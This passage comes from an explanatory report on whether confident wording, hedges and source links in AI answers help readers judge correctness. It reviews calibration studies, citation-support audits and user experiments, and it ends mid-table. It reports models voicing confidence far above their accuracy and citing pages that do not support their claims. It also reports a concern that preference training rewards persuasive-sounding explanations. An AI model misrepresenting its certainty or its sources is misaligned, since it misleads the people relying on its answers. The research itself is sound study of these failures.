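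Small effects take many votes to detect. If a one-unit advantage in bold type really wins 50.3% of votes, a randomised experiment would need roughly 170,000 votes for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. Detecting the effect of length would take about 560. Formatting could still affect whether readers notice a mistake more than it affects which answer they prefer, since a list might make a wrong item easier to find or make a weak argument look orderly.

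LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned to run randomised trials of length and formatting, but the 2025 work on sentiment was still observational. Bold type would be easy to test in a randomised trial, because chat software can show or hide it without changing the words. Lists are harder to test, because clipped phrases don't read like a normal paragraph once the bullets are removed.

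## Do readers learn from the wording how sure the model is?

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens or from its verbalised confidence, which is the certainty or doubt it states in words or numbers. Readers of a chat window normally see only the verbalised confidence. A phrase such as "I'm not sure" would be a useful warning if it appeared mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, but recent tests show that a model's wording is at best a weak guide to whether its answer is right.

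### Probabilities and words

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D when it answers and rescale them to add up to 1. If A then gets 0.7, the model's internal confidence in A is 70%. For an open question, they can ask the model whether its own answer is true or false and use the probability it gives to "true".

To compare either kind of confidence with accuracy, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

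calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 60 of 100 answers and gets 36 of them right (60%). It states 55% confidence in the other 40 and gets 20 right (50%). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.23, so its confidence is off by 23 percentage points on average.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared the two kinds of confidence in five small open models. After each question, they asked the model for the probability that its answer was correct. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question.

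| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, internal probabilities | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

On average, the models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their internal confidence. Llama's internal probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but its stated confidence did not reflect them. Gemma's internal probabilities were themselves far too high, so wording that matched them would still have misled readers.

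On four easier tests, the models' stated confidence was often calibrated about as well as their internal probabilities, and sometimes better. The large gap appeared when the models were mostly guessing, which is when readers most need a warning.

A model may also express doubt better in words than in numbers. For *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, so a reader can say only that it might be in the blue box. In stories like this, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in a sentence and 27% of the time when it could say "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it wrongly chose 5 in 80% of cases.

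Mazzaccara and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. They identified patterns of internal activity, called features, that were more active when the model expressed doubt. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences, but only 1 of 241 numerical ratings. Suppressing them cut the share of correct expressions of doubt from 99% to zero, whereas suppressing the features most specific to certainty changed nothing. In this model, certainty seems to be the default, and doubt appears only when a small group of features overrides it.

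### Reasoning models and current models

One might expect reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, to describe their doubts more accurately. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on seven open models, the largest of which was DeepSeek-R1. Another model scored how decisive each step of the working sounded, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared this with the model's internal confidence at that step:

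faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

They also compared two ordinary models with versions trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. After this training, Qwen 2.5 questioned and corrected itself more often in its text. On graduate-level questions, its decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but its internal confidence barely changed, going from 0.91 to 0.93. Prompting reasoning models to express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference on average.

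The result depends partly on how researchers define internal confidence. Gani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between confidence based on token probabilities and how decisive the whole trace sounded. The correlation was only 0.10 when they based confidence on how often the model produced a consistent step if it tried again. A model may therefore not have a single level of confidence for its words to match.

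Most of these models are much weaker than the best commercial ones, so the gap of 60 to 78 points may not apply to the best models. Evidence on the wording of stronger models is thinner but also discouraging. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on MRI scanners, examined 5,460 free-text answers from four models and found that phrases expressing doubt predicted errors no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50). The benchmark's list of costs includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

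The problem therefore seems to have persisted in leading models into 2026, at least on this specialised subject. None of these studies covers the flagship models released in autumn 2026, whose answers may convey uncertainty better.

### Doubt in ordinary answers

People rarely ask a chatbot how confident it is, so the doubt it expresses unprompted matters more to them. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured this unprompted doubt in five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. They asked the models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

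The models asked for clarification on, or declined to answer, about a third of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for complete questions. Yet they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, not a significant difference. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

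Across both versions, the models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones. A hedge therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 2.2. The absence of a hedge multiplies them by only 0.85, so it gives readers little reassurance. Because three-quarters of wrong answers had no hedge, the AUROC was 0.56. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, so a chat product with different instructions could get different results.

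### What readers make of an explanation

Readers rely more on answers that sound more confident. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% of those introduced by either "I'm quite sure it's" or "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on 68% of answers introduced by a plain "I would answer it's". Small differences in wording could matter a lot, as the gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" shows. However, the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact order of the phrases is uncertain.

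Steyvers and colleagues tested readers with explanations that models had written. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, and the models got 55%, 50% and 63% of them right. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They could not see the model's probabilities.

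In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' normal explanations. The researchers compared the participants' confidence with the models' in two ways:

calibration gap = readers' calibration error − model's calibration error

discrimination gap = model's AUROC − readers' AUROC

AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Model's AUROC | Readers' AUROC | Discrimination gap |
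|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

Chance is 0.5, so readers' advantage over chance was only about a third to two-fifths of the models'. The explanations gave readers much less information about which answers were likely to be wrong than the models had.

There was also a calibration gap for all three models. People who read GPT-3.5's explanations had a calibration error of about 0.29, far higher than the model's own. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic had almost the same error (0.289) as the others (0.292).

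### Longer explanations

In their second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the model confidence stated in them ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, contained only the answer and the confidence phrase.

People's confidence rose with the model's stated confidence and with the length of its explanation. The researchers measured the evidence for the effect of length with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference. A Bayes factor above 10 counts as strong evidence of a difference. It was 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, and over 100 for short explanations compared with the bare phrase.

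Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no difference.

People in this experiment judged longer explanations more likely to be correct, whereas Arena's votes showed only that people prefer longer answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models trained on such preferences may learn to write explanations that sound more convincing than they should.

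### Matching the words to the probabilities

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, *p*. They used a simple rule with two thresholds:

- if *p* is at or below the lower threshold, the model says it is not sure
- if *p* is between the thresholds, it says it is somewhat sure
- if *p* is above the upper threshold, it says it is sure

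They tested this rule on ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those of explanations whose wording happened to fit it, instead of running a new experiment. Both gaps were smaller in these data than with the models' normal explanations. The evidence for better discrimination was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and moderate for PaLM 2.

The improvement makes sense because readers' confidence followed the wording, which the rule matched to the model's probabilities. The method therefore depends on how good those probabilities are. It would have helped much less with Gemma 3 4B on MMLU-Pro, where the model's internal confidence was off by 50 points. The participants had also seen confidence phrases that did not follow the rule, so people might learn to trust an assistant's phrases more if it always followed the rule.

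Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence helped people judge its answers but did not make their own final answers more accurate, because someone who correctly doubts a physics answer still needs to know some physics to replace it. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

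### "I'm not sure" or "it's not clear"?

Doubt expressed in an answer may be more useful when people can look up the answer themselves. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw replies from a fictional "AI System A", which the researchers adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight replies were wrong.

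One group saw the replies with no expressions of doubt. For a second group, half the replies began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". For a third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems…". The researchers chose at random which replies would express doubt, so those replies were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
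|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Replies that expressed doubt in the first person significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and their willingness to use it, and significantly raised accuracy, compared with replies that expressed no doubt. Replies that expressed doubt impersonally had no significant effect on any of the three. People's beliefs about whether the system was competent and honest barely changed with either wording.

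To gain accuracy, people who saw first-person doubt must have become better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, even though the doubt itself gave them no clue which were which. Rejecting more answers indiscriminately makes no difference to accuracy when half of an AI's answers are right.

The most likely explanation is that expressions of doubt led people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the replies that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google". When the AI was wrong, people in this group gave the right answer 52% of the time if the reply expressed doubt and 44% of the time if it didn't. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%.

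Seeing doubt expressed in some replies also seems to have made people more careful with the rest. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw any doubt got 33% of questions right, while the first-person group got 44% right on replies that expressed no doubt. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models, and Kim and colleagues describe their analysis of right and wrong replies as exploratory.

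People may also have understood the two wordings differently. When asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A reader who thinks the question is hard has less reason to expect another source to do better.

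The group with no AI had the highest accuracy, so doubt reduced the harm from a poor system without making it worth using. This result applies to a system that was wrong half the time, and the researchers collected its replies and ran the experiment in 2023. A more accurate assistant could raise people's accuracy, but unnecessary doubt would then make them miss more correct answers.

Microsoft's later guidance for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, gives first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") as an example of wording that can reduce over-reliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

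### When doubt only makes people reject more answers

A later experiment shows how doubt can backfire. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people in Britain recorded exchanges from a puzzle in which a person described a piece and an AI placed it. The person describing the piece could see the finished pattern but not the AI's board. Participants said whether they would accept each placement. Only 36% of the placements were correct.

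The AI's original messages were often vague, so the researchers wrote versions that described exactly which piece it had placed. They then made two versions that expressed doubt in some of these descriptions. The first used the true answers to express doubt about roughly half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones. The second expressed doubt when the AI's estimates of which piece the person meant were widely spread, as a real product could do. The last column below is calculated from the acceptance rates and the 36% accuracy.

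| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | Right decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43 |
| Precise description | 79% | 57% | 56 |
| Description, with doubt on actual errors | 74% | 36% | 67 |
| Description, with doubt from the AI's own estimates | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% | 68 |

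Expressing doubt about the placements the AI got wrong helped almost as much as showing people the board. Expressing doubt based on the AI's own estimates made people accept fewer placements but did not improve their decisions. The AI was wrong so often that rejecting more placements at random would have helped, but people rejected a larger share of the correct placements than of the wrong ones. The differences between adding doubt based on the AI's estimates and giving the precise description alone were not significant, so they show no benefit but don't establish harm.

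The cause was that the AI could not tell its right placements from its wrong ones any better than chance in these exchanges. When it expressed doubt about a correct placement, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. Wrong placements shown without doubt may have gained credibility. People accepted 62% of them, compared with 56% when none of the AI's messages expressed doubt, though this difference was also not significant.

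Poelitz and colleagues write that the earlier medical experiment also found no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues, who ran it, report a significant gain when the model expressed doubt in the first person. Their participants could search the web, so even randomly placed doubt could lead them to the right answer. The puzzle participants had only the recording, so doubt could help them only if it appeared mostly on errors.

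If readers can't check and react to doubt in the same way on every answer, its effect is easy to calculate:

improvement in discrimination = fall in acceptance caused by doubt × (share of wrong answers with doubt − share of correct answers with doubt)

Suppose doubt lowers acceptance of an answer by 40 percentage points. If it appears equally often on right and wrong answers, discrimination doesn't improve. If it appears at the rates Sadi and colleagues measured, discrimination improves by about 5 points (40 × (0.247 − 0.111)). If it appears on half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, discrimination improves by 20 points.

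Hedges need to be more selective as models become more accurate, because there are more correct answers to hedge by mistake. In every 100 answers, a model that is right 80% of the time and hedges at Sadi and colleagues' rates would hedge about 5 of its 20 wrong answers and about 9 of its 80 correct ones. Someone who rejected every hedged answer would lose 9 correct answers to avoid 5 errors. Someone who looked up those 14 answers instead could catch the 5 errors and keep the 9 correct answers, but would still miss the 15 errors that weren't hedged.

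People may also prefer a moderate amount of doubt, whether or not it matches the AI's accuracy. In an experiment based on the word-guessing game Codenames, Zhengtao Xu and co-authors found that a medium level of stated uncertainty produced more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than a high or low level, however accurate the AI was. A company that chose its wording to satisfy users could therefore end up expressing moderate doubt in every answer, which would not help readers find the wrong ones.

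When a request is unclear, a model can ask a question instead of hedging. In tests on the puzzle, GPT-5 asked for clarification on 22% of the instructions that had led to a wrong placement in the original recordings and 11% of those that had led to a correct one. The newer GPT-5.5 asked about only 6% of all instructions, too few to show whether it asked at the right times.

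## Do citations raise trust even when the sources do not support the answer?

A reader who can't tell from the wording whether to believe an answer may look for a source link. A link seems to be better evidence than a confident tone because anyone can open the page and check. Its value depends on citation support, meaning whether the cited page backs the claim beside it. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found many links to pages that don't. People seem to trust answers more when they have links, but the evidence that irrelevant links raise trust almost as much as good ones is weaker than it first looks.

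### How a link comes to stand beside a claim

Some products search for pages before the model writes, and the model cites those pages in its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Google uses it for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes each overview from pages the search system has found.

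A model can depart from a source even when the right page is in its input. It also draws on its training, and it predicts a citation code in the same way as any other token. Asked about remote work, it might write that staff can work from home three days a week, or more if human resources approves, and cite the employee handbook for the whole sentence. The handbook allows three days but requires a manager, not human resources, to approve more.

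Other products have the model answer from its training, then search for pages that resemble the finished answer. Because the answer wasn't based on these pages, they may cover the same topic without containing the same facts. Readers can't see which method a product used. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that Google sometimes adds links to its overviews after the text is written, but their audit could not test this.

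The position of a link can also make it unclear which text the link supports. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues collected answers from several products for *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025). ChatGPT with GPT-4o highlighted the text that belonged to each source, but GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat usually put links at the end of a sentence or paragraph, so readers had to guess how much of it each link covered.

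Xu and colleagues sorted the unsupported claims in Google's overviews into three kinds. Most often, no cited page mentioned the claim. For example, one overview listed the ticketing site AXS as a place to buy tickets for the Coachella music festival, but none of its sources mentioned AXS. Less often, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In the remaining cases, the cited pages disagreed with each other, for instance about the year a film came out. An unsupported claim can still be true, and AXS may well have sold those tickets, but readers can't confirm it from the cited pages.

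### How often links fail

In early 2025, some AI search tools often gave links that did not work. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center tested eight of them for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review that March. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results.

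The chatbots were asked to trace quotations to their source articles, and they answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited links that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, so these figures don't show how often links fail in ordinary answers.

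Later audits checked whether the cited pages backed the text. *DeepTRACE* (2025) covered three AI search engines, including Perplexity and You.com. Vykopal and colleagues asked four chat assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 made to real biomedical sources. Xu and colleagues studied Google's overviews for trending searches, and Agnoli and colleagues studied them for health questions.

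| Audit | When | What the audit counted | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTRACE | 2025 | Citations by three AI search engines | 40–68% |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Late 2025 | Factual claims by four chat assistants | 74% (Qwen Chat) to 86% (Perplexity) |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Single facts in Google's overviews | 89% |
| OpenBioRQ | 2026 | Citations to biomedical sources | 37% fully, 47% partly |
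| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Cited statements in Google's health overviews | 47%, or 57% after correction |

Results vary just as widely for deep research agents, which search many pages and write long reports. In *DeepTRACE*, the share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's agent to 97.5% for the worst agent. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy was between 78% and 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

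Broken links may now be a smaller problem than working links to the wrong page. In *OpenBioRQ*, almost all the sources cited by two of the three models existed, but about 16% of the real citations across all three pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. With a second AI judge, the figure was about 11%. None of these audits covers the flagship chat models released in autumn 2026.

### Why two audits of Google disagree

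Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims were unsupported, while Agnoli and colleagues found that 43% to 53% were unsupported for the same Google feature five months later. The topic can't explain the gap, because health had the highest rate of support in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 95%. Harder questions may explain some of it. Agnoli and colleagues used realistic health questions with a median length of 31 words, whereas most of the trending searches in the earlier audit were a few words long. But in the later study, support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex.

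Differences in method probably matter more. Xu and colleagues split each overview into single facts and accepted a fact if any page cited in that overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues judged whole statements against the pages attached to them. The overviews they studied averaged about 41 words per statement, enough for several facts. If a statement contains three facts, and each independently has an 89% chance of being supported, all three will be supported about 70% of the time (0.89³).

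The judges also differed in strictness. Agnoli and colleagues used a program called HallOumi, which found support for 54% of a sample of 100 statements, while human coders found support for 67%. They therefore raised their overall estimate from 47% to 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. The 11% in the earlier audit may be too high, because the researchers couldn't read cited social media posts and weather pages had changed before they could be saved. If the social media posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%.

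A careful reader checking long statements about health against their links would probably find a rate of support closer to the lower one. The higher rate is how often a single fact from a popular search appears somewhere among the sources.

### A supported answer can still be wrong

A cited source can support a claim that is false, since a model can accurately repeat a false page. Vykopal and colleagues found at least one disinformation source in about 15% of GPT-5's conversations, although sources supported its claims 85% of the time.

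Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade Google's overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. They found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and the share of its statements supported by its sources (a correlation of 0.01). Of the 3,481 overviews, the 327 without links earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and the rest earned 39%.

On these figures, readers can tell almost nothing about an overview's quality from whether it has links, although the comparison may hide a small advantage for links. Overviews without links were more common on high-risk questions, which included emergencies, and overviews generally scored well on those because they told people to seek urgent care.

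### Do people trust random links?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how links affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut any longer than three sentences down to three.

Each person saw no citations, one citation or five on every answer. Once an answer was complete, the software sent the text to Google and took the top results as links. It showed these links to 110 people. Ding and colleagues call these links valid, although nobody checked that the pages supported the answers. Another 87 people saw random links that the software had found for earlier participants' questions. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and people had to hover over a number to see its web address.

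| Citations | Average trust | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

People trusted answers with one or five citations significantly more than answers with none. The difference between one and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues then used a regression to separate valid links from random ones:

trust = baseline + 0.394 (if the answer has citations) − 0.268 (if the citations are random) + adjustments for demographics

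Valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with no citations, and random citations raised it by 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points. Both published coefficients are significant, but the first compares valid citations with none, and the second compares random citations with valid ones. The abstract's claim that trust rose "even when the citations were random" depends on the 0.126-point difference between random citations and none, for which the paper reports no test.

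The standard error, estimated from the group sizes and the spread of ratings, is about 0.11, which gives a range of roughly −0.08 to 0.34 for the gain from random citations over no citations. The gain is larger in the raw averages. Answers with citations scored 0.41 above answers without, compared with a gap of 0.28 in the regression. If answers with random citations still scored 0.268 below those with valid ones, the raw gap would put them about 0.26 above answers with no citations.

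Even that larger gain is uncertain, because the published analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as independent. Each person gave about ten, and some people probably rate everything highly. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors would be about 1.9 times as large as the published ones. The gain from valid citations would still be significant, but neither estimate of the gain from random citations would be, and nor would the difference between valid and random citations.

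Ding and colleagues made one direct comparison between answers with random links and answers without citations, including random-link answers only if people had inspected the links. The random-link answers averaged 7.55 and the answers without citations averaged 7.73, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.38). This doesn't settle the question, because people may have inspected links when they already had doubts. The comparison also leaves out answers whose links nobody inspected, where people were least likely to notice that a link was random.

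The lower trust in answers with random citations is hard to explain. People could discover that a link was random only by moving the mouse over it, which they did for about one answer in ten. If both groups trusted uninspected answers equally, inspected answers would have to score about 2.7 points lower with random links to lower the average by 0.268. Inspected answers with random links scored only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Ding and colleagues also found no drop in trust on later questions after someone had inspected a link. Chance differences between the groups or the questions they asked may account for much of the gap.

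The experiment is good evidence that people trust a short answer more when it has citations, though the answers with links appeared after a slight delay, which may have contributed. It is only weak evidence that random links raise trust. Nobody graded the answers, so the experiment can't show whether citations made people better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Votes for answers with more citations

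In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied citations in more ordinary use. Between March and May 2025 they ran a section of Chatbot Arena for models with web search, and collected 24,069 conversations from 11,650 people in 136 countries, along with 12,652 votes. They added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS had done for length and formatting. The last column shows the votes their coefficients predict for two equally strong models.

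| Feature | Coefficient | Predicted share of votes with a one-unit advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Links to technology sites | 0.073 | 51.8% |
| Links to community sites and blogs | 0.061 | 51.5% |
| Links to social media | 0.057 | 51.4% |
| Links to Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48.2% |

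These coefficients come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as many extra votes as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that people may respond to the mere presence of citations.

The study classified citations by having Gemini 2.5 Flash divide each answer into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. This was expensive, so the study covered only about 800 conversations this way, roughly 100 for each of eight types of request. Human experts checked some of the labels. Even if every one of those conversations ended in a clear vote, the coefficients would have margins of error of about 0.14 or more. Voters could therefore value supporting citations considerably more than irrelevant ones without this analysis detecting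 it.

The label "irrelevant" also covers different kinds of failure. Gemini was told to use it only for claims completely unrelated to the page, but when Miroyan and colleagues inspected examples, they found some claims that the model had inferred from the page with only subtle differences. A reasonable reader who opened the link might accept such a citation. Other claims were on loosely related topics or relied on connections the model had made up.

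A larger problem is that the voting data are only correlational. Longer answers make more claims, so they have room for more citations, both supporting and irrelevant. Both kinds could be correlated with more votes even if voters ignored the links and just liked the extra detail. The coefficient for the number of citations has the same problem, because the regression behind it appears to have left out length. Models that read more search results also cite more pages. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests with a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount, but the extra material may have improved its answers as well as adding links.

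Voters' preferences for certain sources could also reflect content. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia did badly because its articles are often long and broad, and unsuitable for questions about recent events. In one contest about sports news, an answer citing a news outlet with more up-to-date information beat one citing Wikipedia. The voter may have preferred the newer facts without caring which site was cited.

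### Why five citations beat one in one study only

The two studies had conflicting results on whether extra citations help, but the number of citations varied in different ways. Ding and colleagues' software added links to a finished answer, so an answer with five citations contained no more information than it did with one. In Search Arena, the answers differed along with the number of citations, so a model that cited seven pages might have covered more of the question than one that cited three.

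The citation layout also differed. Ding and colleagues put all five citation numbers in a single list on an answer of at most three sentences, where the extra four could easily seem redundant. In Search Arena, answers were usually hundreds of words long and averaged about six citations, attached to different claims, so another citation could make a further part of the answer look sourced.

Voters in Search Arena could also compare two answers side by side, so they would notice if one had seven links and the other had three. Each of Ding and colleagues' participants saw the same number of links on every answer and had no reason to think of five as a lot. Side-by-side voting may therefore exaggerate how much the number of links matters to people using an ordinary chat window.

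Ding and colleagues' result does not rule out a benefit from extra citations. Going from one citation to five raised ratings by an estimated 0.07 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2 even if all the ratings were independent. Because the same people gave repeated ratings, the margin could be twice as large, and the true gain could then be as large as the gain from adding the first citation. A randomised test could settle this by hiding some of the links in longer answers without changing the text.

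### Do sources matter only for factual questions?

People may care about sources for some questions and not for others. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowd workers to compare pairs of answers to 30 questions. They built one answer in each pair from relevant passages and made the other worse, either by having a language model write it without any passages or by using passages that covered only one aspect of the topic. Workers chose the answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with an explanation and chose again.

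The explanations took three forms. Source attribution listed the passages behind the better answer and labelled the other as having "no traceable origin". Factual grounding linked each statement in the better answer to a passage and added a warning that nobody could reliably check the claims in the other. The third form showed whether an answer had left out important aspects of the topic.

Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. They switched from the worse answer to the better one 27 times after seeing links for individual statements, 23 times after seeing a list of sources, and 19 times after learning about missing aspects. The researchers attached sources only to the better answers, so the presence of sources was informative in this experiment. Sources also helped people reject wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance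 on Large Language Models*.

Workers commented that sources often decided how they judged answers to factual questions. One wrote that without citations an answer's numbers "can't be verified". They tended to dismiss sources on matters of taste or opinion, and one wrote: "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". Łajewska and Balog recommend showing source-based explanations mainly for factual topics.

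This pattern is plausible, but it comes from what people wrote, and the experiment did not test it. The researchers gave most of the factual questions to the two source-based explanations and most of the controversial ones to the explanation about missing aspects, so the effects of question type and explanation type can't be separated. Six of the 21 workers also supplied 60% of the comparisons. Everyone judged each pair a second time after reading a blunt warning about the worse answer, so some may have changed their judgment because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

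In Search Arena, the number of citations was most strongly associated with votes on requests for analysis, such as weighing the pros and cons of nuclear energy. It had no significant association with votes on requests for practical guidance, such as how to install a piece of software, so these results don't fit a simple division between factual and subjective questions either. Readers may want to know whose arguments an analysis draws on, but they can check instructions by trying them.

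## Do people check the sources, and does their layout matter?

A source link can help a reader catch an error only if the reader follows it, and most readers don't. In a study of Google searches in March 2025, people clicked a cited source on about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI summary. Designers can make sources easier to reach, and in experiments, layout changed how people handled them. But so far there is little evidence that a better layout helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

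### What people write back

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin looked for signs that users check answers in real conversations. They collected 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, which contains publicly shared conversations with several chatbots, and WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from users who had opted in. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified each of these replies as accepting the answer, checking it (such as "What is your source?"), or challenging it by disputing it or offering a correction.

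Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies. Phrases invoking research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but a written web address appeared in only 1.33%.

A person reviewed a small sample of the phrases that the software had flagged and found that only 67% were genuine appeals to authority, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The figure for web addresses probably understates how often users saw sources. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers contained a web address, yet *ShareChat* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that most Perplexity conversations cite between 1 and 20 sources. The collection stores some sources separately from the text and has lost others. Among the Perplexity answers whose wording suggested a citation, 39.8% had no source left in the record.

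Biswas and Lin then tested which features of an answer were associated with each kind of reply. In the table, a value of 1.10 under "Checking" means that if 10 users normally check for every 100 who accept, 11 check for every 100 who accept after an answer with that feature.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
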